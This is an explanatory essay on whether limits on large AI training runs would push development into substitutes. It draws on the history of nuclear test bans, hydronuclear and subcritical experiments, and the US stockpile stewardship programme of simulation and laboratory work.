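# Do limits on AI training push development into substitutes? The precedent of nuclear test bans and simulation

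## What is being compared, and what would count as displacement?

Governments sometimes restrict a technology by banning only one step in its development. The best-known case is the ban on nuclear explosive tests, experiments in which a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction releases explosive energy. The major nuclear powers stopped these tests but kept their weapons, and their laboratories turned to supercomputers and smaller experiments to do part of the same work. Some researchers now propose a similar limit on the very large computations that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Whether such a limit would slow AI development or mainly redirect it depends on how much of the work those computations do now could be done by other methods.

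### What a nuclear test was for

In a modern nuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium or uranium until a runaway chain reaction begins. The energy from this first stage, the primary, compresses and ignites a second, thermonuclear stage. According to the Arms Control Association's 1997 article *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*, a typical weapon has some 4,000 parts, and engineers can test most of them without a nuclear explosion. For instance, they can fire the detonators separately or drop a complete bomb with an inert warhead. But only a nuclear explosion showed the whole sequence of nuclear stages working.

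Countries tested nuclear weapons partly to prove new designs. The United States typically used about six explosions to develop each new model, and France reportedly used about 22. Reliability tests checked whether the production version performed like the prototype, or whether a weapon would still work in extreme cold or with old tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield and decays over the years. Safety tests were meant to show that an accident that set off the chemical explosive at a single point would not cause a nuclear explosion. Militaries also wanted to measure the effects of nuclear weapons, and physicists wanted data on materials at pressures and temperatures that chemical explosives cannot reach. Even before the ban, the nuclear powers did most stockpile maintenance without nuclear explosions.

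### Restrictions on testing since 1963

States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, more than half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but its parties went on testing underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A post in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was still awaiting approval in the US Senate during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The United States carried out its last explosive test in 1992 and has kept to a moratorium since.

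The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) followed in 1996. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the consensus their rules required, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes this history as unusual for a disarmament treaty. Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty take this to rule out any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

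Thirty years on, the CTBT is still not in force. By July 2026 it had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing Treaty universalisation* (2026) from the CTBTO, the treaty's monitoring organisation. The treaty can enter into force only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

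States have nonetheless largely observed the ban. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. The United States has accused China of conducting a very low-yield test in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. President Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the United States had not conducted a test by late September 2026.

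### What a training run is

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer runs data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers start with pre-training on a large and varied body of data, then usually improve the model with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Using the finished model is called inference.

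A training run's size is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; the rate would then be its speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, would need more than 300 years to complete 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days.

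A standard formula estimates the total in advance:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its training, which implies about 16 trillion tokens under the formula.

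This number is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training, officials can verify it afterwards, and it tracks performance. As training computation increases, with data and parameters increasing to match, a model's error falls in a fairly regular way, though what the model can do improves less smoothly. A training run also differs from a nuclear test because it produces the model itself, whereas a test gave designers information about a weapon they had already built.

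### Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The thresholds that governments have adopted and researchers have proposed differ by a factor of a hundred. At the strict end, Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The other thresholds, as Rahman described them in May 2026, attach duties to large training runs but still allow them.

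| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | Law |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reporting to the government | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 |
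| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition | Proposal |

Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. All three exceed the proposed ban's limit, but only GPT-4 and GPT-5 exceed the European threshold, and none reaches California's.

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July,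 amended the Act by postponing the duties for high-risk systems and adding two prohibitions. The rules for general-purpose models remain in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The threshold also appears to be unchanged. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists eleven changes, none of them to the threshold, though it leaves out some smaller amendments. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules started to apply, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

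The choice of which computation a threshold counts matters as much as its level. Estimates of training computation usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier trial runs and later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act counts computation for all activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Neither count includes inference after release, which for a widely used model can eventually exceed the training computation by several orders of magnitude. A developer could use any of these omissions to move work out of the count.

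### Displacement and the offset share

Displacement is the shift of effort from a restricted activity to another that serves the same end. The move from atmospheric to underground testing after 1963 is a plain example. The offset share is the fraction of a restriction's direct effect that such substitutes restore:

net effect = direct effect × (1 − offset share)

Suppose a ban removes 100 units of some activity and substitutes restore 30. The offset share is 0.3, and the activity falls by a net 70 units. At an offset share of 0 the ban has its full effect, and at 1 it has none. A share above 1 would mean that the ban had increased the activity.

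Secret violation and displacement can both weaken a rule, but they are different problems. Rahman simulated a developer who breaks a compute limit by splitting a training run among many small sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips, joined by ordinary internet connections. In the simulation, exceeding 10^24 FLOP took hardware worth $1.6 million, exceeding 10^25 took about $31 million, and exceeding 10^26 took $3.8 billion. The largest run was so inefficient that its model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. A developer who instead obeyed the limit and spent the same money on small experiments and better algorithms would be displacing effort, and inspectors could not stop that by enforcing the limit more strictly.

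Applying the formula requires a baseline, because only the extra work that a restriction causes counts as displacement. Developers would improve their algorithms every year even without a cap, and those improvements would also have helped the larger runs that the cap forbids.

The offset share also depends on the unit used, so a quoted share means little without its unit. Suppose a cap holds a developer to 10^25 FLOP when it would otherwise have used 10^26, and spurs additional improvements that make each operation three times as productive. The capped run is then worth 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Measured in operations, the cap removed 9 × 10^25 and the improvements restored 2 × 10^25, an offset share of 22 per cent. Measured in factors of ten, the cap removed one factor and the improvements restored about half of it, an offset share of 48 per cent. Factors of ten suit AI better because performance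 tends to rise with each multiplication of computation.

Nuclear testing has no natural unit. Counting explosions would be misleading, because a laboratory can stop every explosion and still obtain some of what the explosions were for. It is better to judge each purpose separately. The 1997 article from the Arms Control Association forecast that under the CTBT the nuclear powers could keep their existing weapons safe and reliable for at least several decades, but could not develop radically new designs such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. If that forecast was right, a single offset share for the whole test ban would average a value near 1 for maintaining existing weapons with a value near 0 for developing radically new ones.

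The first question about any substitute is how well it serves the original purpose. The others are who can use it and whether outsiders can observe it. If a method works only for laboratories with long experience or very large computers, a ban can hold back newcomers even if it barely slows the leaders. The CTBT's monitoring network, which had 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified in July 2026, can detect explosions but not computer simulations. Similarly, the largest AI data centres are impossible to hide, in Rahman's assessment, because of their size and power consumption, but small experiments don't need such buildings.

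The strong form of the claim is that bans only move development out of sight. This requires an offset share close to 1 for the purposes that matter, and substitutes that are harder to observe than the activity they replace. A lasting gap in what developers can achieve would count against it, as would substitutes that inspectors can see and count. The weak form is that bans slow development, but by less than they seem to. This requires only an offset share between 0 and 1, which is likely for almost any restriction, so the useful questions are how large the share is and how fast it grows as the substitutes improve.

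## What did the test ban forbid, and what did it leave open?

How much banned work a laboratory can replace depends first on what the ban covers. The 1963 treaty restricted tests by location and the 1974 treaty by yield. Even a ban on all nuclear tests has to define a test, because weapons scientists can make a nuclear reaction almost as small as they like. Governments had to decide how large a reaction counted as a test.

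### The moratorium of 1958–61

The United States voluntarily suspended nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union followed after two more tests in November. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, American officials set no policy on very small experiments at the time. They needed one within a year, because in June 1959 two Los Alamos designers warned that some weapons in the stockpile might not be safe against accidental detonation at a single point. Earlier safety tests had seemed reassuring, but the new analysis suggested that the outcome depended heavily on which point detonated first.

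The warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military restricted how crews handled them and halted some production. The computers of the day could not resolve the doubt, and changing a design normally required testing it again, which the moratorium prohibited.

Los Alamos instead proposed hydronuclear experiments, which use chemical explosives to compress a device containing so little fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) that it releases very little nuclear energy. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told President Eisenhower that no nuclear yield would exceed the energy of one pound of chemical explosive. Eisenhower approved, and officials in Washington told the laboratory that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

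The first hydronuclear experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, and the Livermore laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada. In the early series, the largest nuclear energy release equalled about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. The largest in the whole Los Alamos programme, in June 1961, equalled four-tenths of a pound, or about 180 grams. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the work until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described it in a 1976 memoir. Soviet scientists also conducted numerous such experiments, with yields under 100 kilograms, according to Russian sources cited in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995).

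As a substitute for full testing, the experiments were good at finding faults but poor at fixing them. They confirmed the danger in one weapon, and the laboratory could fit a safer version because it happened to have tested that version at full yield before the moratorium. When a B-52 later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the chemical explosive in one of its bombs detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the change. For a second weapon, the laboratory worked out a safe design but couldn't tell how powerful it would be, so the weapon had to wait until full testing resumed in late 1961. The final design then required a long series of explosions.

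Thorn and Westervelt concluded that hydronuclear experiments could contribute essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, which use a little fusion fuel to increase the fission yield, because that fuel ignites only after a considerable nuclear explosion is under way. Both thought a test ban risky, which gave them reason to stress the limits of the alternative. But Cochran and Paine, who wrote for an environmental group that supported the ban, also judged the experiments marginal at best for checking the reliability of existing weapons. Unlike Thorn and Westervelt, they argued that a newcomer trying to improve simple fission weapons could learn something useful from them. They also read the Los Alamos record as including at least one experiment to develop a new low-yield warhead, so the safety programme may not have been purely about safety.

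The exemption soon grew. During test-ban talks with Britain and the Soviet Union in the late 1970s, US agencies argued at length over which experiments to protect. They settled on a limit of 100 pounds, about 250 times the largest Los Alamos release, before the talks collapsed.

### Bargaining over a permitted yield, 1993–95

Negotiations on the CTBT opened in Geneva in January 1994. The five recognised nuclear powers held separate discussions to try to agree on how large a test they could still allow themselves. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), written during the talks, records the yields they reportedly wanted and when they gave them up.

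| State | Yield it wanted to permit (TNT equivalent) | When it accepted zero |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg (4 lb); the Pentagon later sought 500 tons | 11 August 1995 |
| Britain | 40–50 kg | 14 September 1995 |
| Russia | At least 10 tons | 23 October 1995 |
| France | 100–300 tons | 10 August 1995 |
| China | Officially none; reportedly several hundred tons if others kept a threshold | Official position throughout, with an exception for "peaceful" explosions |

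The United States could ask for the smallest allowance because it had the best instruments and computers, so it could learn the most from a tiny experiment. The others wanted larger tests to make up for weaker equipment. According to Acronym, China's official demand for zero was largely tactical, because Beijing believed that a threshold of a few kilograms would benefit only the Americans. Any small allowance would have favoured whoever had the best substitutes for testing, which made it hard to agree on any number except zero.

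American officials were also divided, and in 1993 they had fought over a proposed one-kiloton threshold. In the spring of 1994 the Defense Department, on advice from Los Alamos, urged a series of hydronuclear experiments to record a benchmark for each weapon type before the treaty was complete. Scientists at Livermore disputed their value, and the government put off a decision. Cochran and Paine reported that the White House then made a private bargain with the military. Under that bargain, the Pentagon gave up its demand for an easy right to leave the treaty after ten years, and in return it could reopen the question of yield once states had renewed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

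That renewal came in May 1995, and the Defense Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff began pressing to allow tests of up to 500 tons. The Energy Department, the arms control agency and parts of the State Department opposed them. The heads of the weapons laboratories had also asked for experiments below one kiloton, according to a former laboratory director quoted in *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table* (Spring and Dodge, 2013), a Heritage Foundation paper critical of the treaty.

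The Energy Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, how useful small nuclear tests would be. JASON's report, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), found that keeping a test's yield below 4 pounds of TNT equivalent meant changing the weapon so drastically that the test revealed little about the original. At best, such a test could confirm that a weapon was safe against a single-point accident, which didn't need further confirmation for the US arsenal. Tests of up to 100 tons gave a partial and possibly misleading picture of performance.

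In a test of about 500 tons, designers could watch the fusion fuel begin to burn, which would give them some confidence that a remanufactured weapon would still work. But they would need to repeat such tests indefinitely as the weapons aged, and a treaty that allowed this would no longer be a comprehensive ban. A very serious fault might call for a test above 10 kilotons, and the United States could withdraw from the treaty to conduct one. The panel did want to keep experiments that used explosives and fissile material without reaching a self-sustaining reaction.

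Drell and colleagues reached these conclusions about a country that had already conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and they assumed it would develop no new weapon designs. The findings don't apply to a state that has conducted few tests, or to one that wants new weapons.

### Why the United States chose zero

President Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1995). His adviser Robert Bell explained the reasoning to reporters the same day (White House, *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy*, 1995). Bell said every agency agreed that the United States would need no tests once its programme of simulation and laboratory work was fully running, in about ten years. The Pentagon wanted to allow 500 tons only as insurance until then, in case an indispensable weapon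 developed a fault so serious that engineers had to rebuild the whole design.

Clinton's advisers thought other countries were very unlikely to accept a 500-ton limit. To cover the risk that officials could no longer certify a critical weapon, they relied instead on a public commitment that the president would then consider leaving the treaty. The decision therefore rested partly on confidence in substitutes that did not yet exist. Clinton's written statement also acknowledged that US monitoring could not detect very low-yield tests with high confidence.

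### An explosion without a definition

The treaty does not define the "nuclear explosion" that Article I forbids. Australia proposed the central wording in March 1995, when negotiators still considered it broad enough to allow low-yield tests. After August, the same wording came to mean a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield.

Thorn and Westervelt had suggested a different definition, in which a nuclear explosion begins when fission releases about as much energy per gram as chemical explosive does. Under that definition, every experiment at Los Alamos would have been legal. India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy from compressing fissile or fusion material. Indonesia went furthest and wanted to prohibit all testing of nuclear weapons, explosive or not, including computer simulation and laboratory fusion. Most delegations thought this went beyond the purpose of the treaty, and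 some feared that checking compliance would be far too intrusive and expensive. Negotiators could therefore have banned the substitutes for explosive testing, but chose not to. Anyone defining a training run for an AI rule would face the same choice about substitutes.

The Clinton administration told the Senate that a formal definition was "unnecessary and would be problematic". According to the Arms Control Association's 1997 article, the administration instead listed permitted activities, including explosive experiments with subcritical amounts of fissile material, small fusion experiments and the running of nuclear reactors.

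The zero-yield standard, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction, is therefore an interpretation based on the negotiating record and on what governments have declared since. Critics have objected for years to the treaty's lack of a definition. Spring and Dodge argued that Russia and China do not share the American interpretation. The State Department has responded by compiling statements from diplomats and leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers. The Daily Signal dismissed these statements because the treaty text itself contains no definition.

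### Telling a subcritical experiment from a hydronuclear one

When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases about three neutrons. Some escape from the metal and others are lost in ways that cause no further splitting. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, which physicists write as k. If k is below 1, the material is subcritical and every chain of fissions dies out. At k = 0.9, for instance, a single initial fission leads on average to

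1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 fissions

in total, and then the reaction stops. If k is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone contains nearly 14,000 fissions and the number is still growing. A subcritical experiment shocks fissile material with chemical explosives while keeping k below 1 throughout.

"Zero yield" allows some atoms to split, so zero-yield experiments differ less from hydronuclear ones than the names suggest. Thorn and Westervelt noted that only a few of the Los Alamos experiments reached criticality, the point where k equals 1. By that description, most of the programme that Eisenhower approved in secret would be legal under the zero-yield standard today.

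From a distance the two kinds of experiment look much the same. Both use chemical explosives and toxic plutonium, so laboratories tend to carry them out underground at old test sites, with similar preparations. A seismometer records the combined shock and cannot separate any nuclear release from the chemical blast, which is far larger. In the devices Cochran and Paine considered, which held 50 to 100 pounds of explosive, a nuclear release equivalent to a thousandth of a pound would add at most one part in 50,000 to the blast. Even the 4 pounds that the United States once wanted to permit would add only 4 to 8 per cent.

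Instruments beside a subcritical experiment can detect a very small nuclear yield. Drell and colleagues judged that on-site monitors could count neutrons without learning secrets about the weapon's design. According to the Arms Control Association, American scientists conducting two subcritical experiments in 1997 used techniques that would have revealed a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a milligram of explosive, and they reported none. Outsiders can be sure there was no such yield only if the host country gives them access or they trust its measurements.

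### Disputes over very small tests

Accusations since then have mostly concerned events near this boundary. In June 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had carried out weapons tests that "created nuclear yield". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* called the statement vague and a significant shift from other recent US assessments, which had suggested that Russia was complying. Arms Control Wonk said the statement might represent the view of only part of the intelligence community.

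Suspicion of China followed a similar course. A 2020 State Department report pointed to activity at Lop Nur, China's test site, and to a lack of transparency there. Some press coverage turned this into a suggestion of secret testing, though, as Arms Control Wonk objected, the report had not quite said that.

When President Trump issued his testing order in October 2025, it was unclear which kind of test he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that Russia had just tested two delivery systems, a missile and an underwater drone, without any nuclear explosion. Trump had addressed his order to the Pentagon, which tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads. The United States also already "tests" its weapons routinely, through subcritical experiments and component inspections. Vice President Vance spoke of checking that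 the arsenal functions properly, and Defense Secretary Hegseth of "resuming testing", but neither specified the kind of test. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed full explosive tests, other nations would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

The administration gave details of its case against China on 6 February 2026, when Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted an explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). Tests of that size would be far above the hydronuclear range and close to what France and the Pentagon had wanted to keep in 1995. US officials also alleged that China had muffled the seismic signal of the 2020 test to hide it. Later that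 month, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw warned that the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage" (New Kerala, *US accuses China of yield-producing nuclear test, warns of 'intolerable disadvantage'*, 2026).

*US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026) recalls that China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for American testing. A Chinese ambassador also cited a statement by the head of the CTBTO that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That doesn't clear China, since a very small or muffled explosion might not show those characteristics. US officials say that one of the network's stations did pick up a seismic signal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

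Independent evidence has not resolved the allegation. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined satellite images of Lop Nur and found nothing conclusive either way, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. In mid-February, the Polish research institute PISM noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed the allegation, although it fitted earlier speculation by outside experts.

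On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the US weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site. The CTBT did not forbid the explosion because it was not nuclear. NNSA (2026) says the experiment was meant to improve detection of low-yield explosions, especially muffled ones like the test it accuses China of conducting. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled the air for chemical and radioactive tracers. They plan to use the data to check their models of underground explosions and refine the software that identifies them.

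The Trump administration had meanwhile been holding quiet talks with Beijing about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By 6 October, it was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). If such visits allowed neutron measurements during experiments, each side could check directly whether the other was staying below criticality.

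## What did the weapons laboratories build in place of tests?

President Clinton chose the zero-yield ban before American scientists had the tools to replace testing. To win the support of the weapons laboratories and the military, he promised a long and expensive programme to build those tools. That programme, stockpile stewardship, maintains nuclear weapons by simulation, experiment and inspection instead of explosive tests.

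### The bargain of 1995

Clinton ordered the programme nearly two years before he chose zero yield. When he announced that choice on 11 August 1995, he said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without testing (Clinton, 1995, *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*). He added that success would require support from his administration and Congress "over the next decade and beyond".

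Clinton also set six conditions, known as safeguards, for joining the treaty. According to International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, a State Department text, the United States would run the stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments and keep modern laboratories that could attract and retain nuclear scientists. It would stay able to resume testing, and would improve its monitoring of the treaty and its intelligence on other countries' weapons. Finally, Clinton committed to consider leaving the treaty over a serious fault in the US weapons.

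Pentagon officials had worried that the government might find a fault in the arsenal but lack the political will to test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000). Largely to reassure them, Clinton required the laboratory directors and military leaders to assess the weapons every year. By early 2000 the defence and energy secretaries had certified the arsenal four years in a row.

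Foreign Policy In Focus, a policy group critical of the administration, wrote that Clinton had "bought" the laboratories' support with the programme. The laboratories had a financial interest in it, which is a reason for some caution about their own accounts of how well the substitutes work. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director in 2000, also made a technical argument that explosions had shown designers when their calculations were wrong. Tarter saw no chance that designers could keep from fooling themselves about how good they were without the new facilities.

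Support from Congress was less reliable. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, and the House tried to cut $600 million from the stewardship programme, which cost about $4.5 billion a year. Victor Reis, a chief architect of the programme, thought the treaty had failed because senators never debated it together with the safeguards. The United States still kept to its testing moratorium and continued the programme.

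### Why the laboratories needed faster computers

Designers had used computer models long before the ban. But *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Zimmerman and Dorn, 2002) explained that those models contained poorly understood numbers, which designers often had to adjust until the calculation agreed with a test. That method is little help with a weapon that has changed since the last explosion. The Energy Department and its three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) therefore created the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). Its aim was to predict a weapon's behaviour from physics, using much faster computers and checking the results against records of past tests.

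Much of the extra speed was for simulation in three dimensions. A newly built weapon is roughly symmetrical around an axis, so a designer can save work by simulating a flat slice and assuming the rest behaves the same way. A crack, a corroded patch or an accidental detonation on one side breaks the symmetry, and the designer then has to simulate the full volume. With 1,000 grid cells in each direction, a slice has a million cells and the full volume has a billion.

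Finer detail costs even more. Halving the width of each cell means twice as many cells in each of three directions. The simulation must also advance in time steps half as long, so that a shock wave does not skip over a cell between one step and the next. For a grid n times finer in each direction, the work grows as

n³ × n = n⁴

A grid twice as fine therefore takes 16 times as much computation, and one ten times as fine takes 10,000 times as much.

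In 2000 the laboratories were aiming for a computing speed of 100 trillion operations per second. David Cooper, who ran computing at Livermore after 30 years in supercomputing at NASA, thought this was nearly as hard as the moon landing. The laboratories passed that target in 2005 and went on to build faster machines. The table shows some of their fastest, with speeds on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations.

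| Computer | Laboratory | Year of result | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Blue Gene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2025 | 1.8 × 10^18 |

El Capitan is about 1.7 million times as fast as ASCI Red. Under the fourth-power rule, it could run a simulation with a grid about 36 times finer in the same time. If a laboratory also moved from a slice 1,000 cells across to the full volume, the grid could be only about six times finer.

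El Capitan cost $600 million, according to The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*, compared with $174 million for Trinity, an earlier machine at Los Alamos. El Capitan was the world's fastest ranked computer until June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, overtook it. El Capitan was still second in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

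### What the computers still cannot do

A National Academies report on the next generation of weapons computing, quoted in The Next Platform, concluded that building larger versions of today's machines is no longer a workable strategy. The committee's example was a three-dimensional simulation of high explosive detonating. Making it ten times finer requires 1,000 times as much storage. Even on a correspondingly larger computer that divided the work perfectly, the simulation would take at least ten times as long, because the time steps have to run one after another. A calculation that now takes several weeks would take about a year or more, which the committee considered infeasible.

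Adding processors without making the grid finer doesn't help much either, because they soon spend their time exchanging data. El Capitan's speed on a second benchmark, which depends more heavily on moving data, gives an idea of the problem. It reached 17.41 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*. That is less than 1 per cent of its Linpack speed.

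The laboratories also depend on commercial manufacturers. The committee warned that these companies increasingly design hardware for cloud services and machine learning, whose needs overlap only partly with those of weapons work. It thought that perhaps no company would take the financial risk of building a future system for NNSA. That has not happened so far. In November 2025, NVIDIA and HPE were building new supercomputers for Los Alamos, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

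### Experiments on the parts of an explosion

Simulation also requires measurements of how materials behave inside a weapon. Joseph Martz, who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, called testing "the world's biggest shortcut" because designers could find out whether a weapon worked without understanding every detail. After 1992 the laboratories divided the sequence of a nuclear detonation into parts and built different facilities to study them.

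To study the implosion, the early part of a weapon's detonation, researchers at the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility at Los Alamos set off explosives around a mock weapon and X-ray it from two directions. The material moves at more than 10,000 miles per hour. Another metal replaces the plutonium, so no chain reaction can occur. In 2000, Air & Space Forces Magazine put the facility's expected cost at nearly $260 million.

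Subcritical experiments use real plutonium and take place in tunnels nearly 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, where the United States carried out an explosive test in 1990. In *Answers from underground*, a Los Alamos article (Gibson, 2025), Ron Cosimi, a former director of underground tests, recalled suggesting after the moratorium that the laboratories reuse the site. At first, workers dug a new alcove for each experiment and filled it with grout afterwards. The experiments now take place inside steel vessels, so scientists can reuse the same room. Since 2003 a pair of X-ray machines, Cygnus, has recorded how the plutonium moves, how its density changes and how evenly it implodes.

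The United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024, according to *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024). Los Alamos planned to start another series in early 2026, so the total may since have risen. Physics Today's *US conducts subcritical nuclear test* (2006) counted 23 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2006, which leaves only 11 for the next 18 years or so. By comparison, the United States averaged more than 20 explosive tests a year between 1945 and 1992.

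Counting experiments understates the progress, however. The 27th, Pollux, used a new instrument that collected more data than all the earlier experiments combined, according to an NNSA official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But a single experiment can take more than five years to prepare and carry out, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Chronology of a subcrit* (2025), so a designer with an unexpected question may wait years for an answer.

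Cygnus also leaves gaps that the laboratories are now spending billions of dollars to fill. Scorpius, a 400-foot accelerator, will take four X-ray images of plutonium near the end of an implosion, a stage that scientists still do not fully understand. Zeus will fire a burst of neutrons into the plutonium as explosives compress it. The neutrons will split some atoms, which will give off gamma rays, and a detector will use these to measure how close the plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction. This is in effect a measurement of k, which determines whether an experiment is subcritical or forbidden.

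Fusion takes place later in a nuclear explosion, and scientists study it with the help of two large machines. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore uses 192 laser beams to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. It was the first facility to achieve ignition, meaning that the fusion released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. On 7 April 2025 it produced a record 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The previous record was 5.2 megajoules. The 2.08 megajoules does not include the much larger amount of electricity needed to fire the lasers.

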